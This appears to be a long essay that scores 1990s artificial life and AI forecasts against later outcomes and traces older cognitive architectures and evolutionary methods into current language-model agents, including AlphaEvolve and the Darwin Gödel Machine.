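Genes specified both the network and the chemistry, and some took effect only at a certain age. When two norns mated, the game mixed their genes and occasionally introduced mutations, so players could breed animals that no one had designed. Many players traded their norns over the Internet.

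The game sold hundreds of thousands of copies and led to several sequels, making it one of the most widely distributed artificial life systems ever. Its combination of network, chemistry and genes worked as engineering, and a home computer of 1996 could run several of its simulated animals at once.

The popularity of norns doesn't show that their brains resembled real ones, or even that the brains were what players liked. In the same year, the Japanese company Bandai released the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet on a key ring that ran on little more than timers and counters for hunger and happiness, and sold tens of millions of them. People evidently grow attached to simulated animals that have no neural network. Breeding norns was also not much of a test of open-ended evolution, because players usually chose which animals would mate, as pigeon breeders do.

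The closure of Grand's company in the early 2000s is equally uninformative about the theory, since game studios fail because of costs, competition and changing tastes. A better test of Grand's design would have been to give some players norns whose networks could not learn and see whether those players noticed.

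## Dated forecasts and their outcomes

In *Artificial Life* (1990), J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted that organisms designed by people but able to reproduce and evolve would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, or between 2040 and 2090. Few people in the 1990s programs made such clear forecasts, so judging the others requires some rules.

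### How to score an old forecast

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh define a prediction as any statement about future AI that evidence could show to be false. This includes dates, plans, conditional forecasts and claims that something is impossible. If a claim isn't testable as written, they look for the most reasonable version that is. They warn against broadening a view one dislikes or narrowing a view one likes. They score only the original statement and ignore its author's later clarifications.

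Forecasters can be poor judges of their own record. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting predictions that came true up to two years late. The volunteers rated them true or weakly true in 42 percent of their assessments. In his own reviews, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one and 127 of 147 in another.

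Farmer and Belin thought it "quite possible" that researchers could sequence the entire human genome by 2000. Taken literally, no outcome could prove that wrong, but a reasonable reading is that they expected sequencing to be finished at about that time. That was roughly right, since researchers announced a working draft in 2000 and completed the project in 2003.

Leaving the date off a forecast helps optimists more than skeptics. An undated forecast that machines will do something can come true but has no deadline to miss, while a claim that they never will can be proved wrong at any time.

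A forecast stays undecided if it depends on a condition that nobody met. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could match the brain's computing power in about ten years. No government paid for one. *The death of artificial life*, a blog retrospective, quotes the mathematician John Conway as having no doubt that his Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, would produce creatures able to write doctoral theses if the board were large enough. No one can build a board that size, so his claim can't be tested.

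### The forecasts and their scores

In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) hoped that evolution inside computers would produce complex software and eventually intelligence. Hugo de Garis, who led a "brain builder" group in Japan, said in his 1997 talk *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* that he expected to have an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. At MIT, Rodney Brooks was building a humanoid robot called Cog, with the philosopher Daniel Dennett as an adviser. In Texas, Douglas Lenat was running Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that his staff wrote by hand.

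Three other forecasters worked outside these programs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, extrapolated computing power, which required no theory of how the mind works. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not do what AI researchers were attempting.

| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
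| Farmer and Belin | Artificial organisms will reproduce and evolve | 2040–2090 | Undecided |
| Farmer and Belin | Computers will have roughly the power of a brain | About 2025 | Held up |
| Ray | Evolution in computers can produce complex, useful software | None | Undecided |
| Ray | Evolution is the most promising route to machine intelligence | None | Refuted |
| de Garis | An artificial brain will have a billion neurons | 2001 | Refuted |
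| Brooks | Cog will progress from bodily skills to abstract thought | During the project | Refuted |
| Dennett | If Cog can converse, it will be an authority on its own states | None | Undecided |
| Lenat | Cyc will know enough to learn mainly by reading | Mid-1990s | Refuted |
| Moravec | Home computers will have the power of a brain | Before 2030 | Undecided |
| Moravec | Machines will match people at everything | About 2048 | Undecided |
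| Penrose | No computer can match what human mathematical understanding achieves | None | Refuted |
| Penrose | Computation alone cannot produce consciousness | None | Undecided |
| Dreyfus | Hand-written facts and rules will not produce common sense | None | Held up |
| Dreyfus | A network needs a humanlike body and needs to generalize as people do | None | Refuted for language |

### Evolving organisms and software

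Farmer and Belin treated hardware and software separately. For hardware, they assumed the brain has about 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, which comes to 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, and on that trend computers would match the brain in about 2025. They noted that an error of a factor of 1,000 in their figure for the brain would move the date by only twenty years.

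This forecast was, if anything, too cautious. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second. A dollar's worth of chip therefore matched a brain by Farmer and Belin's estimate, and $1,000 worth would match a brain that needed a thousand times more computing power than they estimated. These are peak speeds for the chip alone, but the margin is large enough to allow for that.

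They knew that progress in software was harder to date. They expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century if it needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs, and much later if it needed a long series of specialized discoveries. They judged that computer viruses already had most of the properties of life but lacked stability under small changes and the ability to evolve without a programmer's help. Slack's *Virtual Evolution*, a 1994 magazine profile of Ray, quotes a similar forecast from Langton, that people will be able to create life by the middle of the twenty-first century. Neither forecast is due yet.

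Ray gave no date. He wanted to design a digital world rich enough to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared in a relatively short time. He did not think he could design digital giraffes himself, but believed that evolution could "complete the job" and that intelligence would be the next step. He estimated that a single computer with a complex enough environment would cost $300 million, so he planned to borrow spare time on thousands of machines over the Internet. The Japanese laboratory that paid for this hoped some of the resulting programs would be marketable. Ray declined to guess what they would do and thought it better to start without a particular product in mind.

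In 1993, Ray claimed that evolution was the most promising way to achieve machine intelligence, if machine intelligence was possible at all. That claim was wrong, because the leading AI systems of 2026 came from training neural networks, not from evolution. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), he wrote that digital life presumably had the potential to lead to intelligent beings. The networked version of Tierra did not produce programs of growing complexity, and Ray later moved on to studying genomes, but one failed system does not rule out that possibility.

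### A brain, a robot and a store of common sense

De Garis worked at ATR, the Kyoto laboratory that had hired Ray. *CAM-Brain* (de Garis, 1996) describes his plan to evolve thousands of small neural networks in special hardware and connect them into one brain. By 1997 his group had circuits with 10 million neurons, and he expected to reach a billion on time.

The machine reached 74.5 million neurons, about 7 percent of the billion-neuron target. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, a press report on the company that built it, reports that the 2001 Guinness Book of World Records named it the world's most complex artificial brain. The demonstration was a simulated robot cat that could walk. In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, de Garis says the project "died prematurely" because Starlab, the Belgian company he had joined in 2000, went bankrupt. The bankruptcy doesn't explain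 the missed target, because according to *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, he was already calling a billion neurons the "original aim" in a 1999 talk, before he joined Starlab.

Reaching a billion neurons would also have proved little, since the number of neurons doesn't measure what a brain can do. De Garis apparently came to doubt the approach himself. The profile *Hugo de Garis* quotes him as saying that real AI would have to wait until people could scan the brain, probably a decade or two later. This forecast failed too, because language models were developed without brain scans.

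Brooks began work on Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and arms, in 1993. He and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein proposed that it would learn to think by building on its bodily experience, taking on increasingly abstract tasks. In about ten years, Cog learned to follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things and imitate a nod. These were real achievements in robotics, but Cog never progressed to anything like abstract thought.

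Dennett was more guarded about consciousness than much of the press coverage was. In a 1994 paper on the practical requirements for a conscious robot, he wrote that the Cog team was not trying to build one. He doubted that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way people are, mainly because it would cost too much. But he argued that if Cog could ever hold a robust conversation, it would rival the engineers watching its internal monitors as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling. Cog never held such a conversation, so his claim about it remains undecided. Language models do converse, and the J-space experiments show one way to examine the question in them, by comparing what a model said it was thinking of with its internal activity.

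Lenat justified Cyc by arguing that writers leave out what everyone knows. Nobody explains in a news story that dead people don't buy groceries, so a program would need a large stock of such facts before it could learn much from reading. He started the project in 1984 and expected Cyc to have enough of these facts by the mid-1990s to learn mostly by reading and asking questions. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take about 350 person-years.

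Lenat's staff spent well over a thousand person-years on Cyc and entered tens of millions of statements, but people were still writing them by hand decades later. Cyc found commercial uses, and Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. But he missed his timetable, and the reasoning behind it was also wrong, because language models learn from ordinary text without anyone first writing down what everyone knows.

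### Moravec's computing curve

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second,

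or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to reach this before 2030, and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. This is weak support, because he had no independent way to measure that efficiency and would probably have found one-tenth or one-hundredth just as plausible.

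His estimate of the brain's computing power had also changed. It rose from 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in 1974 to 10<sup>13</sup> in the 1980s, when he extrapolated from the retina by number of neurons, and to 10<sup>14</sup> when he extrapolated by volume instead. His forecast date hardly moved after the mid-1980s, because the cost of computing fell faster than he had expected.

The hardware forecast is on course but still undecided, because it runs until 2030. Grace (2015) found that prices were still close to Moravec's curve. By Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is above his threshold, but only about 4.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> on 32-bit numbers, which is below it. If the recent growth of 49 percent a year continues, 32-bit operations will pass the threshold in about 2028. These figures are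 for AI chips rather than complete home computers, and an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions.

Moravec also pictured human skills as a landscape that computing power was slowly flooding. The water had already covered arithmetic and had just reached the foothills, where he placed chess and theorem proving. In 1996, for example, a program had proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. He expected the flood to cover the peaks, which were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century.

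By late 2026 machines have matched or passed people at the skills Moravec placed in the foothills of his landscape, such as chess and theorem proving, but they still struggle with the physical skills he placed on the peaks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Moravec also placed social interaction on a peak, yet language models could hold a fluent conversation several years before they could do original research in mathematics. His order was therefore at least partly wrong, although written conversation is only part of social life.

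### What Penrose said machines could not do

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that human mathematical understanding is not a computation. He adapted a proof that goes back to Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Let C<sub>q</sub>(n) be the qth computer program running on the number n. Suppose that a procedure A(q, n) stops only when it has established that C<sub>q</sub>(n) will never stop. If q and n are the same number, A depends on that number alone, so it must itself be one of the programs on the list, say the kth. Running it on k gives

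A(k, k) = C<sub>k</sub>(k).

If A is sound, meaning that it never gives a false result, and A(k, k) stops, then C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops. But these are the same computation, so if A is sound, A(k, k) must run forever. A therefore cannot establish that the computation runs forever, but a person who knows that A is sound can see this immediately. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by any algorithm that they could know to be sound.

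The usual reply is that mathematicians may be using a procedure whose soundness they can't know. They make mistakes, and none of them can inspect the procedure their own brain follows. Armstrong and colleagues find a similar gap in an earlier version of the argument by the philosopher John Lucas. It assumes that a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything its axioms imply, but neither computers nor people reason this way. They draw a weaker prediction from Lucas, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, and so far it has not been a noticeable one.

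Unlike Lucas's argument, Penrose's view set a limit on what machines could achieve. He held that understanding requires awareness, that awareness comes from physical processes in the brain which no computer can simulate, and that the difference between people and computers would eventually show in behavior. He explicitly applied this to machines that learn. The most reasonable testable version of his view is that computers will be worse than human mathematicians at establishing mathematical truths.

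In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when a solution would come, because it required new insight. It was proved with AI in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Many of the new proofs are written in code that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts in October, and about 45 percent came with such code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof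 of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

These models learned from mathematics that people wrote, and they only propose proofs, which a separate program confirms. Someone defending Penrose could cite both facts, but his claim covered every computation, and a model and a checker together are still a computation. Gödel's theorem applies to this pair as it does to any sound system, so there are truths it will never prove, but nobody has shown that human mathematicians escape the same limit.

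The proofs break the link Penrose made between mathematical ability and consciousness, because he expected machines without awareness to fail at mathematics. They don't settle whether computation can produce consciousness, since a model could prove even the Riemann hypothesis without feeling anything. Either these models have some awareness or research mathematics doesn't require it, and the evidence so far doesn't show which.

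### Dreyfus on rules and bodies

In 1992 Dreyfus published *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book. He argued that common sense is mostly practical skill, like knowing how far to stand from someone in conversation, rather than a store of facts. A program with a list of facts would also need rules to decide which mattered, then more rules for applying those rules. Cyc was the obvious target, and its history supports his argument. Later systems that handle everyday situations well did not gain that ability from hand-written rules.

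Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously but expected them to struggle too. A network can generalize from examples in many ways, and he thought it would generalize as people do only if it had something like their bodies, needs and emotions. Language models have none of these, yet they routinely interpret ambiguous sentences and unfamiliar stories much as people do, perhaps because they learned from text written by people with bodies. But his forecast was about what the machine itself would need, and it was wrong for language and is still undecided for physical skills.

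Dreyfus's mixed record goes back to 1965, when he compared AI to alchemy in a paper for the RAND Corporation. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with recognizing in that paper how hard ambiguous language would be to handle and with predicting that the optimism of the time would fade. He also wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly toward building intelligent digital machines. Dreyfus later denied having said that such achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues judge him by the original text.

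They also use Dreyfus to show how little credentials help in judging a forecast. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, included some of the best-qualified people alive, and their proposal was careful and specific. Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. A sensible reader would have trusted the Dartmouth group, but Dreyfus was much closer to the truth.

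### Computing trends and architectures

Forecasts based on computing trends did better than forecasts based on a design for a mind. Farmer and Belin's hardware estimate held up, and Moravec's is on course. Kurzweil relied on the same trends, and Armstrong and colleagues consider his 42 percent success rate impressive because many of his predictions were specific. The billion-neuron brain, Cog and Cyc all fell short of their builders' expectations.

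The comparison is not quite fair, because the trend forecasters attempted an easier task. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress by "grind", which mostly takes money and steady work, from progress that depends on insight. Making chips faster is largely grind, as was sequencing the genome. Lenat and Brooks needed new ideas to work by a set date. Moravec's forecast that machines would match human abilities is much harder to confirm than his forecast about chips, and most of it isn't due for another two decades.

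The sample is also very small and not random. People remember de Garis because his target was so bold, and Moravec because his chart still looks good. A trend forecaster who extrapolated the wrong curve in 1995 has probably been forgotten. The successes are not independent either, since Farmer and Belin cited Moravec's 1988 book for their hardware estimate. A larger collection gives much less reason to trust anyone's dates. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012, and found them little better than random guesses. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years from the date of the forecast, and the experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's. To compare the two methods properly, someone would have to gather all the dated forecasts of the 1990s and sort them by method before checking how any turned out.

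## Lineage: tracing 1990s mechanisms into current AI systems

A mechanism can survive even when its inventor's forecasts fail. Current AI agents keep separate memories, recover from errors and evolve programs, as systems did in the 1990s. Later developers may have borrowed these mechanisms (lineage) or rediscovered them independently (convergence). The mechanisms proved useful either way, but only lineage shows that the original research helped anyone later.

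Citations are the usual evidence of lineage, but they can mislead. A designer can cite a respectable ancestor after building the system, or pick up an idea from a colleague without learning where it came from. Details that could easily have been different are better evidence. Two agents that both neglect old memories may have been designed independently to solve the same problem, because any long-running agent has to limit what it retrieves. But an agent that used ACT-R's decay formula with d set to 0.5 would almost certainly have inherited it.

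Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a village populated by language-model agents, seems to have inherited the general idea of an agent architecture from older work but to use its own rule for forgetting. The paper discusses Soar and TacAir-Soar as predecessors, and its agents retrieve memories partly by how recent they are. But a memory's recency score falls by the same proportion every hour, whereas activation in ACT-R drops quickly at first and then slowly.

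### Coding relation and depth separately

The most systematic attempt to trace such connections is Haodi Fan and Zucong Lan's review of July 2026, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. They compared ten historical architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, EPIC and Franklin's LIDA, with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialized systems. Each comparison gets one code for the kind of relation:

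- **E1:** the new system's developers name the old architecture and connect it to this mechanism.
- **E2:** the new system has a corresponding structure of stored information and control.
- **E3:** it solves the same problem with a materially different organization.
- **E4:** the layout is similar, but the reviewers found no evidence that anyone transferred the idea.

A second code measures how much of the mechanism the new system implements. D0 means a shared idea or label, D1 a function with a comparable role, and D2 an explicit record of the relevant information. At D3, an event automatically triggers the mechanism. At D4, experience also changes how the system uses it later. An agent that only stores its intentions is at D2, while KnowNo, which asks a person for help when it is too uncertain, is at D3.

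Comparing ACT-R's memory with AgeMem shows how the codes combine. AgeMem, a specialized system, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to decide when to store, update or discard a memory. It reaches D4 because experience changes the agent's later behavior. It has nothing like ACT-R's activation equations, so its relation to ACT-R is only E3.

The review's detailed table contains 19 comparisons, some of which cover several current systems:

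| Relation | At D2 | At D3 | At D4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, documented lineage | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E2, similar structure | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| E3, same problem, different organization | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| E4, similar layout only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Few 1990s mechanisms have a documented line of descent into current AI systems. The only E1 entry concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures, in which an agent commits to a plan and keeps to it until some condition makes it reconsider. A few current systems deliberately put a language model inside this kind of controller.

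However, the table probably undercounts lineage. Fan and Lan list LLM-ACTR, which combines a language model with control like ACT-R's, as an explicit bridge between old and new, but it is not among the 19 entries. Global Workspace Agents gets E2 for its resemblance to LIDA, although its name refers to the theory that LIDA implements. The reviewers also looked for the deepest implementation of each mechanism rather than a representative sample, so the table can't show how often agent designers have read the old papers.

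The codes are provisional. One person assigned them, and although Fan and Lan prepared material for a second coder, no second coder had yet checked them. At least one entry is inconsistent with the coding rules, which give the match between EPIC and AIOS, a system that schedules agents' use of resources, as an example of E4, while the table codes it E3. A second coder might well move several other entries by one step.

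### Soar's impasse in pieces

When a Soar agent reaches an impasse, it works out what to do in a separate substate, and chunking saves the result as a rule. Fan and Lan divide this sequence into three parts and look for each in current systems.

They find the first part, a response that depends on the kind of failure, in PALADIN and AgentDebugX. PALADIN sorts tool errors into types and retrieves a recovery for each type. AgentDebugX finds the cause of a failure, attempts a repair and runs the task again. As in Soar, the diagnosis determines what happens next, but the repair doesn't have its own protected workspace. A bad repair could therefore alter the main task before anyone notices that the diagnosis was wrong. This comparison gets E3 and D3.

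Shepherd supplies something closer to a protected workspace. It records an agent's run so that a supervising agent can return to an earlier point, make a copy and try another course without destroying the original record. Fan and Lan give it E2 and D3. Unlike Soar, it does not automatically open a copy when a particular kind of impasse occurs, or return a defined type of result from that copy.

The third part is learning. AgentHER turns failed attempts into training data, and Reflexion has the model write a comment on what went wrong and read it before the next attempt. Both change later behavior, so they rate E3 and D4. But a rule made by chunking fires only when its conditions hold, while Reflexion's comment is ordinary English, so the model has to judge each time whether the advice applies.

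The codes also omit a difference in what triggers each system's response. A Soar agent reaches an impasse because it lacks the knowledge to continue, often before it has done anything, whereas PALADIN and AgentDebugX respond to something that has already gone wrong. KnowNo is closer to Soar in this respect, though Fan and Lan compare it with Sigma, an architecture that reasons with probabilities.

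None of the systems they reviewed joins all the parts of Soar's sequence, one of five combinations of old mechanisms that they say current agents still lack. They originally counted six, but then found that GraSP already had every part of one. It selects stored skills, checks each step, makes limited repairs, and replans if those fail. They found no evidence that GraSP's designers took this combination from ICARUS, the old architecture it most resembles. The designers apparently reached it without drawing on ICARUS, and the other five may also be reached without drawing on the older architectures.

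### What CoALA took from Soar

In one prominent case the borrowing is explicit. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, set out the CoALA framework by importing principles from older architectures. They start from the production rule in its original form, which replaces one string of symbols with another. A language model also extends a string. If X is the prompt and Y a possible continuation, they write

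X → X Y, with probability P(Y | X).

Sumers and colleagues compare a language model to a production system whose learned rules apply with some probability, while the software around the model controls which rules can apply. They use the comparison to explain why cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI. Those architectures worked only where someone could describe the situation in logic, and they needed many hand-written rules. A language model removes both limits, but nobody can read its rules.

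The comparison is too general to be evidence of descent, because X → X Y describes almost any program that adds text to text. CoALA's design is much better evidence, and any agent built to it inherits something from Soar. The design gives an agent a working memory, three long-term memories (for experiences, facts and skills) and a repeated cycle of proposing, evaluating and carrying out actions.

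But much of CoALA comes from later versions of Soar. In the early 1990s, Soar's long-term memory consisted of production rules. Sumers and colleagues cite work from 2007 for Soar's memory of experiences and work from 2016 for its memory of facts. The distinction between these two kinds of memory is older than both works. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) traces CoALA's categories to the psychologist Endel Tulving. The parts of CoALA that come from the Soar of Newell's time are its working memory and decision cycle. Many of the agents CoALA describes also came before it, so their good fit with the framework can't show that they descended from it.

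*The Missing Knowledge Layer* calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but criticizes it for omitting how memories should change. A technical finding should stand until better evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless such corrections become a habit. CoALA puts both in long-term memory and gives no rule for treating them differently. ACT-R had an exact rule, under which every fact fades with disuse, but CoALA adopted the vocabulary of earlier architectures without that rule.

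### Predictions from older designs

Laird, one of Soar's designers, has also studied language-model agents. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) defines a cognitive design pattern as a process or kind of memory that recurs across architectures, whatever algorithm each one uses. In one such pattern, an agent proposes several candidates, commits to one and later reconsiders the commitment. Soar does this with operators, and BDI systems do it with plans.

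Wray and colleagues applied the pattern to ReAct, an influential design in which a language model writes down a thought before each action. ReAct observes and acts, but it has no separate step for committing to anything. They ask whether adding one would improve its reasoning, and leave the question for others to test.

They also compared the memory in Generative Agents with nine features of human episodic memory. It fully had three, partly had three more, and lacked two. They couldn't tell whether it had the ninth. For example, an agent can't deliberately search its memory, and it reflects after a fixed number of observations instead of when an event ends. Researchers often cite this system as an example of episodic memory, which is about half accurate.

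Wray and colleagues identified reconsideration and knowledge compilation as two patterns that language-model agents needed and mostly lacked. Knowledge compilation saves the result of slow reasoning in a form the agent can reuse at once, as chunking does. A year later, Fan and Lan's review included systems that partly implement these patterns. One compares an agent's actions with a graph of its intentions and intervenes when they diverge. Another, SkVM, compiles repeated tasks into code, recompiles after failures and returns to an earlier version if the new one is worse.

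This counts somewhat in favor of the method, although the prediction was fairly safe. Running a large model is expensive, so people who pay for it have good reason to save its results whether or not they know about chunking. A more distinctive prediction, still undecided, is that agents will run into the utility problem. By 1990 Soar's designers had found that matching learned rules could take more time than the rules saved, and Wray and colleagues expect the same trouble once language-model agents store enough compiled knowledge.

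Neither group measured whether adding a mechanism from Soar or ACT-R improves an agent, but Fan and Lan specify how to test this. They would compare versions with and without the mechanism, using the same model, prompt, tools and budget, and remove the stored information, the control and the learning one at a time. They would reject Soar's full sequence if simply retrying worked as well, or if the saved rules did harm. They had not run these experiments, but researchers in evolutionary computing have run comparable ones.

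### Language models as a source of variation

Tierra needed a special programming language so that its programs could survive random mutations. A language model can work with ordinary code because it proposes changes a programmer might make. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system that combines such changes with evolution.

According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. The language model mutates some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) identifies two established techniques that the system uses to keep the population varied. With island models, several populations evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites keeps the best program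 of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if another type scores higher.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes of matrix multiplication and improved on it for 14. The most famous case is multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48. Used repeatedly on larger N × N matrices, the new method needs about N<sup>2.792</sup> steps, compared with N<sup>2.807</sup> for Strassen's.

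Mathematicians later used AlphaEvolve less directly. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), they let it rewrite a program that searches for a better theoretical limit on the number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices. Each version of the program ran for about five hours and could start from the best solution its parent had found. A version could therefore inherit its parent's results as well as its code, which organisms in Tierra could not do. The mathematicians then checked the final limit in exact arithmetic.

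People also now use the method outside the laboratory to breed useful software, as Ray had hoped they would. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes algorithms in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. According to a July 2026 update to an announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), the system is generally available to Google Cloud customers.

But they don't do it the way Ray proposed. AlphaEvolve selects programs by a score that a person chose, which is the kind of evolution Ray wanted to leave behind. It inherits the older 1990s practice of breeding solutions to set problems. Nothing in it competes to survive, and its most useful variations come from a network trained on human-written code.

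### A test of keeping weaker ancestors

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution to agents that rewrite their own code. Part of the name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the 2025 system makes a change and tests the result.

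It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement to itself.
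3. It writes the change into a copy of its code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent. On a second set, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model stayed the same, and the gains came from better editing tools and from procedures such as making several attempts and choosing among them. The gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0 percent with the original agent and 59.5 percent with the evolved one.

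Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without its archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version. It did worse, because one poor change made later improvements harder. In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. In the Avida experiments on EQU, a harmful mutation likewise came just before the crucial one.

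This is good evidence that an old evolutionary idea improves a current agent, although one run took about two weeks, so repeating the comparison often enough to measure the benefit precisely would take a long time. It is weaker evidence of open-ended evolution, which the paper's full title claims. The run lasted 80 rounds and optimized a score that can't exceed 100 percent, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents. Successors relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure computed across all of an agent's descendants.

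The lineage is easier to trace here than for Soar. Zhang and colleagues credit Darwinian evolution and research on open-endedness, and one of them, Jeff Clune, also helped collect the surprising cases from digital evolution. Joel Lehman, who led that collection, helped introduce the use of language models to generate mutations.

The meaning of "open-ended" has changed. Bedau and his colleagues looked for adaptive components that persist in a population. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt a newer definition that depends on an observer. The system must keep producing things that are increasingly hard to predict for an observer with fixed knowledge, while an observer who studies its history gets better at predicting them. An AI research assistant could meet this definition without containing anything that resembles life, so meeting it would not answer the artificial life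 researchers' question.

### Replicators from random code

The old question of whether self-sustaining programs can arise from random code now has a clear answer. In 1990 Rasmussen's random mixture of instructions never produced a self-sustaining organism, and the designers of Tierra and Avida avoided the problem by writing the first ancestor themselves. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google tried again without an ancestor, filling a computer's memory with about 131,000 random programs of 64 bytes each, written in a very small language whose programs can overwrite themselves. They then repeatedly chose two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again.

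The experiment had no set goal or rewards, but programs that copied themselves often appeared and took over. The researchers detected this by compressing the contents of the memory, since a memory full of copies compresses much better than random code. Self-copying programs arose even without random mutations, because programs altered one another as they ran.

The experiment keeps the bottom-up method of the 1990s intact and uses no language model. The result depends on the programming language, as Ray would have expected. In an even simpler language, self-copying programs were possible but did not arise in the researchers' runs. The experiment shows that self-replication can begin without a designer supplying the first organism, but not whether evolution will then keep producing new kinds of things.

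### Populations of language-model agents

Taylor blamed Tierra's limits on a world in which organisms could sense and change very little. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a much richer one. Twenty language-model agents start on a grid, where they need food, can steal energy or give it away, and die after at most 100 steps. They can also reproduce, and offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with random changes. These rules would have been familiar in 1995. The new element is that agents can write texts, called artifacts, and leave them for others to read, copy or revise.

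The designers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for five of them:

| Version | Steps before the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with scarce food | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Agents can't see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
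| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.70 |

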